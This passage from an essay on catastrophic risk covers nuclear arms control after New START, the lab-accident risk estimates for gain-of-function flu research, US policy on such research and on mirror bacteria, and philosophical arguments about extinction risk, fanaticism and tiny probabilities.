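The treaty's supporters also cite the size of the risk. As its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the risk was reaching historic levels, which she called "unacceptable" (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). She gave no number, and someone who considers the weapons unacceptable at any probability doesn't need one. VietnamPlus reports that delegates also raised concerns about the use of AI in the command of nuclear forces.

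### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and had allowed each to inspect the other's forces.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. By October there was no such understanding and no negotiation, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the old limits for a time, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China expanded its own, and insisted that China join any new agreement. China has resisted,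 as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports, and its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Donald Trump said in October that he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China in November, but there was still no new treaty when the review conference opened. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

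New START's limits were never low enough to make a war tolerable. They allowed the United States and Russia a total of 3,100 deployed warheads, 50% more than in the Academies' large war. The treaty's inspections probably did more for safety than its limits, because a government that can check its rival's forces has less reason to assume the worst. Some Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on reducing the danger of accidental war, but they were written to prevent misunderstandings and do not limit the number of weapons.

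## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Governments fund much of the world's research on dangerous microbes and can stop funding it, whereas no authority can shut down a nuclear arsenal. Biologists have also voluntarily halted experiments before anyone was harmed. They and their funders have set limits ranging from extra precautions for risky experiments to a ban on funding the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

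### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most, and called for an international meeting. The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*).

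The scientists who agreed to the moratorium knew of no accident and had no estimate of how likely one was. They were also postponing research they valued. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the new methods would revolutionize molecular biology, although nobody had yet put them to practical use.

The participants decided that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated hazard. They sorted experiments into levels of risk and assigned precautions to each level. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should not yet go ahead because no existing containment was good enough.

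This rule only requires biologists to rank hazards, and they can often agree that one experiment is more dangerous than another even when they can't agree on the probability of an accident. But a ranking doesn't show how much risk remains after precautions, or whether that risk is acceptable. The participants also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and nearly all of them were scientists judging their own field.

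According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Asilomar's rules became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that most recombinant DNA work was safer than feared. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

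Recombinant DNA has caused no known disaster in fifty years, but this may not be because of the precautions, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. Still, the moratorium delayed biologists by only about seven months, which was a short wait given that they did not understand the danger. They could also start cautiously and relax the rules later, because an early mistake would probably have infected only a few laboratory workers. This approach is much riskier with a virus that spreads easily between people, since the first mistake could start a pandemic.

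### How many deaths to expect from one laboratory

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. About 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm. An American advisory board first opposed publishing the studies in full, then supported it in 2012 after seeing revised versions.

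Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the expected loss from such research, starting from accidents at American laboratories licensed to handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. Four people had caught infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, which is about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory per year.

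A simulation put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 10 to 20 per cent, and simpler models put it at 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the wider range by the 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory-year gives a chance of a pandemic of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. If the new virus infected the same share of the roughly 7 billion people alive at the time of the estimate, and killed 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, about 20 million to 1.6 billion people would die. The expected loss is therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for every year that one laboratory does this work. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the original article's upper figure of 1.4 million, which other writers still quote.

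Estimates based on a second set of records, from laboratories run by one of NIH's institutes, are even higher. Staff there caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one infection a year for every 100 full-time workers. At that rate, each full-time worker adds an expected 10,000 to 10 million deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called these calculations illustrative. They said the results might be too high because laboratories doing this work often exceed the usual standards for level 3, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. They said the results might also be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the accident rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2 per cent, and countries with weaker safety standards might take up the research.

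Even the lowest estimate, 2,000 expected deaths a year from one laboratory, is 200,000 times the 0.01 that the British benchmark for large industrial accidents allows at one site. At 10 million dollars per expected death, that risk would cost 20 billion dollars a year. The worst case would be a global catastrophe, killing about 23 per cent of humanity (0.38 × 0.6), but more than 5 billion people would survive, so the calculation gives no probability of extinction.

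### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident reports and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that the American records had little bearing on a facility designed for this work, where ten people handled viruses only inside airtight cabinets. None of the infections in the records involved a virus, so he put the risk for each worker below 1 in 70,000 a year. He then lowered that figure to account for each of his laboratory's precautions.

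The upper end of his range is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from and includes the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, and only his ten workers | 14 times | People with access to a laboratory may spend little time in it |
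| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 3 times | Many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs might not work against an altered virus |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 times | Clinical studies suggest 5 to 8 times |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Somebody must notice the infection first |
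| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 times | The experiments were meant to reveal the danger to people |

Fouchier's first step also infers too much from a short record. If no viral infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That is nearly as high as the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

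Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the precautions fail independently. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, all publicized in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. If a worker in another building catches a virus this way, the airtight cabinets offer no protection, and nobody thinks to give drugs or impose a quarantine.

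Fouchier was right that a purpose-built laboratory should be safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take this into account. But his final number can't be the total risk, because it leaves out the chance that his precautions don't work as he assumed. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 1 in 10,000 a year applies in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his highest figure. Even his own estimate, combined with a death toll of 1.6 billion, which he considered unrealistic, gives about 0.05 expected deaths a year, five times the British benchmark.

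### Whether the research is worth the risk

Fouchier also thought the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory, because flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. The asteroid test for particle colliders relies on the same reasoning, and both are open to the same objection. The comparison with natural pandemics would justify the research if it made those pandemics much less likely or less deadly.

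Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out a problem with Fouchier's defence. If viruses adapted to ferrets are often harmless to people, the research is safer, but its results are also less useful for spotting dangerous viruses in the wild. If only a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, and at least three out of four warnings based on the research are false alarms. They also noted that the 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked a mutation that health officials treated as a warning sign.

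Fouchier's supporters could reply that the experiments proved that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals, which no safer method could have done. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they had used the results to decide where to send teams in Cambodia. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether the results had improved these decisions.

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) proposes a test based on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under this test, scientists may endanger human life only if the humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could achieve them. The test compares an experiment with the best alternative use of the money, such as developing better vaccines. It is stricter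 than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which an experiment might pass even if a safer one would do more good. It still requires an estimate of the risk unless a safer method can provide the same benefits.

### American policy from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It identified 18 NIH projects that might fall under the pause and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was meant to allow time for a careful assessment of risks and benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted someone with no stake in the result to direct that assessment.

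*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, put the chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. The article doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four to include research in other countries, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 2 to 55 per cent.

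The government ended the pause in December 2017 without saying how much of this risk it would accept. It introduced reviews of individual projects instead and announced a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, before that policy had much chance to work, President Trump signed an executive order that halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy. Gain of function is a loose term for research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such work is harmless.

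In the replacement, dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains the rules. The government will not fund research that is likely to produce one of several listed outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". It can still fund less clear cases after an independent body has weighed the risks and benefits. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

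The independent body avoids the conflict of interest that critics saw at Brookhaven. The policy also covers any organism that could cause serious harm, so a scientist can't get around it by choosing a virus that isn't on a list. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomed this breadth in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) because no list could anticipate everything researchers might do.

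The breadth also makes the rules hard to apply. In *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Lipsitch warns that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects were to remain suspended under the new policy. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts say that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

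A numerical limit would not have settled the argument over Fouchier's work, though it would have been clearer in principle. Any limit between the two sides' estimates would forbid the research by one estimate and allow it by the other, so the choice of who calculates the risk would matter more than the limit.

Agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. It applies mainly to federally funded research. Huxiu reports that the government wants new legislation, which only Congress can pass, to cover private research.

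### Mirror bacteria

The American policy also bans funding for mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit together as well as those of an ordinary bacterium, but they would fit badly with the molecules of every other living thing.

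This mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium from much of what kills ordinary bacteria. To make antibodies against a bacterium, the body usually first cuts its proteins into pieces and displays them to other immune cells. The enzymes that cut the proteins evolved to work on left-handed ones and would probably fail on mirror-image ones. In experiments, animals injected with mirror-image proteins have tended to produce few antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror bacterium, and the single-celled predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Many antibiotics would also fail, because their molecules also have a left-handed or right-handed shape.

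In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people and in a large share of animal and plant species, and then persist in soil and water. They thought that making one was at least a decade away. They argued that nobody should create mirror life, and that funders should not support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala had herself been working towards a mirror cell. The co-authors included Thomas Inglesby.

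They gave no probability of disaster. They also rejected containment, the solution reached at Asilomar, even for bacteria designed not to survive outside the laboratory. Such safeguards can fail through mutation or human error, and somebody with a working mirror bacterium could make a version without them.

A shortage of food might slow mirror bacteria down without stopping them. Many of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can live on those. Some immune defences, such as the harsh chemicals that white blood cells release, also don't depend on handedness. Nobody knows whether these defences would be enough, and there are no natural mirror organisms to check predictions against, in the way that physicists could check their calculations against the Moon.

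Other scientists think a ban is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of a distant possibility should not hold back useful research. Mirror-image molecules might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her co-authors did not want to ban these molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell.

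Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 did not agree on where research towards a mirror cell should stop. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could produce drugs cheaply but would also bring a complete mirror organism much closer. Also in 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of 2026 deals with mirror organisms in a footnote, which Wain-Hobson quotes. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror organisms.

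The case for banning mirror bacteria doesn't include a probability of disaster, but it is more specific than a precaution that would forbid almost any technology. Scientists could describe how the disaster would happen, and experiments support some of the steps. A ban would also sacrifice little, since chemists can pursue most of the known benefits by other means. If mirror bacteria had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected loss would be 800,000 deaths, far more than a cheaper way of making some drugs could justify. Supporters of a ban therefore don't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, but they do need good reason to think it isn't as low as 1 in a trillion, which the evidence about immune systems provides.

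Acting early also helps because nobody has yet built a company or a career on mirror bacteria, and a country that gives them up loses no weapon or industry to a rival. Governments could lift a ban if new evidence showed that mirror bacteria were safe, but they might have no way to remove the bacteria from the soil and oceans once they had spread there.

### A limit for an unknown organism

In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group advised that, when samples are brought back from Mars, the chance of releasing even one unsterilized particle 0.01 micrometres across or larger should be kept below 1 in a million. A particle 0.01 micrometres across is smaller than any known virus. The group proposed this limit without knowing whether Mars had any dangerous organisms.

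The limit covers the release of a particle, not the harm it might do. Engineers can use fault trees to study how a release might happen, such as through a capsule cracking on landing or a seal leaking. Nobody can calculate the chance that Martian life exists, survives on Earth and causes disease, so the study group avoided needing that number by setting a strict limit on release.

A limit on release still depends on a judgement about what would happen after a release. If every release killed everybody, a 1 in a million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, slightly more than under the limit attributed to Arthur Compton for the Trinity test. If a released particle had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being alive and that dangerous, the figure would fall to eight. Impacts on Mars have thrown rocks into space for billions of years, and some have landed on Earth without any known harm, which is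 some evidence that the chance is low. But most of those rocks spent a very long time in space, where radiation could have killed organisms that would survive a few months in a sealed tube.

The same limit would be much too weak for a laboratory holding mirror bacteria. Its staff would know that the organisms were alive, and would have no evidence of safety like that from Martian meteorites, which have landed on Earth without known harm.

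## Expected value when all future generations are at stake

A 1 in a million chance of killing everybody means 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people now alive. If we also count everyone who might be born over the next billion years, the expected loss is at least 10 billion lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2013. He concluded that a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than almost anything else a government or charity could do. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether such reasoning is wrong and, if so, at which step.

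### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for 100 years, that makes a billion lives per century for 10 million centuries, or 10^16 lives. Bostrom considered this conservative because it leaves out digital minds and people on other planets. Adrian Kent's figure, in his work on the risk from particle colliders, was ten times higher because he assumed a larger population.

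He then asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. This reduction of 1 in 100 million, or 10^-8, would lower a risk of 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent. Multiplying 10^16 lives by 10^-8 gives 10^8, so the reduction is worth 100 million lives.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on several premises. Bostrom counts a future life as much as a present one, whereas economists usually discount future benefits. In his scenario, ten million lives begin each year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, all the future lives together count as only about 1 billion, and the same reduction in risk is worth 10 lives. But at that rate, one death today matters more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find it hard to see why the date of a benefit should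 matter in itself. It is easier to doubt that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and anyone who does can reject Bostrom's figure without discounting future lives.

Bostrom also assumes that value adds up, so that 10^16 lives are worth 10^16 times as much as one, and a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them is worth one hundred-millionth as much as saving them for certain. He assumes too that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the present danger.

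The calculation also depends on the intervention working. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 100 million in the risk of extinction, and well-meant efforts can backfire. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. Some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it, because a country or company that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. If a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100 million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value is still 2 million lives. But these chances are guesses, and a shift of two percentage points would swap them and turn the expected gain into an expected loss of 2 million lives.

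### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom himself had shown in 2009 where such multiplication can lead. In his story, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic the next day to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but allows a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the promise is true. The expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so Pascal should hand over his wallet.

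One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows, so Pascal can lower the probability faster than the mugger raises the reward. This may protect Pascal from the mugger, but it helps less against Bostrom's calculation, because the number of future lives there comes from how long the Earth may stay habitable and wasn't chosen to persuade anyone.

If Pascal made a mistake, it was fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough good is always better than a certain but modest one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates this view with a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save someone from malaria. The second studies how to run computers on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the same donation has a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Anyone who ranks options by expected value must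 choose the second, even if the first could save a billion people.

Bostrom's 1 in 100 million is far larger than 1 in 10^100. In the United States, traffic kills roughly one person for every 100 million miles people drive, and wearing a seat belt on a short trip is sensible. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas someone who took Bostrom's figure literally would let 99 million people die for certain to reduce risk by the same small amount.

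### Three ways out, all unattractive

Anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his wallet needs a rule that explains why. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

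In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who takes every trade is reckless, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid person stops at some point, where no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of getting it. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Such preferences are intransitive, and they can lead people to pay for a series of exchanges that brings them back to where they started.

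Timidity sounds like common sense, and the simplest reason for it is that value has a ceiling. In that case, how close the world is to the ceiling depends on everything good that has ever happened anywhere. If happy civilisations filled distant galaxies long ago, the world might already be so near the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that, if value has a ceiling, which of two policies is better today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although neither policy can affect them.

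Anyone who proposes a ceiling on value must also decide how high it is. Future generations hardly matter if the lives of the 8 billion people now alive already come close to the ceiling, but Bostrom's calculation is unaffected if the ceiling is far above the value of 10^16 lives. No obvious fact about value determines which is right.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has its own difficulty, which is that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Such a person might not even want to reduce extinction risk, since 10^16 lives is a finite number and some religion or speculative theory of physics may offer a tiny chance of infinitely many. If people who are unsure about recklessness weigh each moral theory by its probability, even a slight belief in recklessness makes their choices reckless.

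Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism anyway, because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

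His main argument is a dilemma. Suppose that no prize with a 1 in a trillion chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If a large enough prize at the same odds is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the lives at stake in both options by 1,000 reverses which option is better, even though each life is worth the same. If no prize is large enough, then the smallest certain benefit, such as curing one headache, is better than a 1 in a trillion chance of anything. In that case, somewhere between 1 in a trillion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that curing a headache at the slightly higher one is better than saving a galaxy at the lower one.

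Tarsney (2023) agrees in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality. The arguments for fanaticism show that rejecting it has unwelcome implications, so calling Bostrom's conclusion fanatical doesn't refute it. But Wilkinson's examples use exact probabilities, and nobody knows a real project's effect on extinction risk to one part in 100 million. Someone can therefore accept fanaticism in theory and still have no reason to trust the number in Bostrom's calculation.

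### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A more direct solution is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and later that century the French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea.

Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error. People may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so they must also be free to ignore those close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below 1 in a million, they may also ignore anything below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually everything. Smith can avoid this by letting the threshold vary between decisions, which he seems to prefer.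 But if the threshold is always below the least likely outcome under consideration, it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that people live only once. Maximizing expected value is a good policy for a gambler who makes the same bet millions of times, because the gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a 1 in a quadrillion bet. Wilkinson answers that this may justify caution about one's own life, but the state of the world depends on the choices of many people, and their long shots can average out. His answer works better for charity than for extinction, because if a gamble with humanity's survival goes wrong, nobody can make the later bets that would balance the loss.

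Beckstead and Thomas also point out that the result of applying a threshold can depend on how we describe the outcomes. A 1 in 2 chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Their improved version sorts outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. This rule no longer depends on how outcomes are described, but it is still timid and has all the drawbacks of timidity.

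Under Buffon's threshold, we could ignore any extinction risk below 1 in 10,000, although such a risk can mean nearly 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Yet the threshold might not rule out Bostrom's calculation, because if a policy lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent, the probabilities of extinction and survival are both still well above the threshold.

We could reject the calculation only by applying the threshold to the chance that the policy makes the difference between the two. But then we would give each of a million such policies no value, even though together they would lower the risk by a percentage point. Farmer's line for nuclear reactors had the same loophole, since an engineer could bring a dangerous accident below the line by dividing it into smaller pieces.

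### Thorstad's result

Thorstad accepts expected value and counts future lives as equal to present ones, but questions whether the future will be long. People who want to make extinction a priority often say that the risk is high; Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad points out that if the risk stays that high, humanity probably has a short future, so there are far fewer future lives to save.

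His simplest model gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v. It has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the next century as well, a chance of (1 − r)² of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected value of surviving this century is therefore

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v/r

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Multiplying that by the value of surviving gives the gain:

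f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, halving it for one century gains the same value whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it protects is worth only five centuries, so the gain is half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only one point but protects a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Removing all of the risk for one century gains at most v, the value of one century, however high the risk is.

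Bostrom's reduction is a fixed amount, 10^-8, rather than a fraction of the risk. Its value in this model is 10^-8 × v/r, which falls as the risk rises. With a billion lives per century and a risk of 20 per cent per century, the reduction is worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million if the future contains 10^16 expected lives. The future would contain that many only if the risk in later centuries were no higher than about 1 in 10 million per century.

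More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than we might expect. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth from now is worth 100 times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's 20 per cent risk gains half of v. If centuries are instead equal in value, permanently lowering the risk by a tenth gains five-ninths of v. Even a permanent reduction of 90 per cent gains only 45 times v, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's figure.

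### Whether the danger will pass

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high only for a while. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. Ord holds a similar view. If they are right, surviving the dangerous period leads to a long and safe future, so reducing today's risk can be extremely valuable.

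Thorstad agrees that this would change the result, but only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
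| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so making one of those centuries safer achieves little. Thorstad sees no good evidence for a short dangerous period. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would lower the risk by so much. Thorstad argues that even if all countries acted as one, decision-makers in the largest countries would be responsible for at most about 20 times as many people as now, which is too small a change to lower the risk that much.

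The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people grow richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and their survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this argument applies better to dangers caused by consumption, such as climate change, than to those caused by new technology. Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that societies divide their spending sensibly, but each country has a reason to leave the cost of protecting the world to others.

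Settling other planets would provide less safety than some people expect. It would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A colony on Mars would give little protection against a hostile AI, or against people willing to carry a deadly virus there.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. Many people who fear AI also expect it to be that powerful, so they have a reason he doesn't address for thinking the dangerous period will be short. But lasting control by one entity could itself be an existential catastrophe.

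Thorstad's result also weakens Bostrom's argument less if we are unsure which view is right. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will last the full billion years. Bostrom's reduction would then be worth at least a million lives (0.01 × 10^16 × 10^-8), far more than 50. Almost all of that value comes from a possibility we consider unlikely, so we are back to the question of how much weight to give an unlikely but enormous benefit.

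### Weitzman's theorem

Economists studying climate change ran into a similar problem. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard proved that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to how much people should give up today to have slightly more in a future that might be catastrophic. He called this result the dismal theorem.

One condition is a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become less probable only slowly as they get more extreme. Adult height has a thin tail, so nobody is four metres tall. The possible effects of climate change have a fatter tail, because scientists must use limited data to estimate both the likely amount of warming and how far actual warming might differ from that amount. Uncertainty about that difference makes extreme outcomes more probable. Weitzman roughly estimated a 1 per cent chance that warming would eventually exceed 20°C.

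The other condition is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people become poorer. In a standard formula, its value is proportional to 1/C^η, where C is a person's consumption and η measures how quickly the value falls as consumption rises. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth as much.

For example, suppose each disaster in a series leaves people with a tenth of what they would have after the one before. With η at 2, the value of an extra dollar rises a hundredfold at each step. If each disaster is 1,000 times less likely than the last, each step contributes a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the one before, and the total is finite. But if each is only ten times less likely, each step contributes ten times as much, and the total is infinite. People should then pay any price today to have one more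 dollar in the worst possible future.

Weitzman didn't believe that society should spend everything on the climate. He avoided the infinite answer by assuming a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. But the recommended spending then depended heavily on where he put the limit, which climate evidence could not settle.

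William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of losing all its consumption, but people don't behave that way. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending on asteroids, dangerous experiments and every other conceivable catastrophe, which is impossible. In his own model of the climate and the economy, disaster occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature and governments did little about it. Governments could also change their policies as they learned from the warming.

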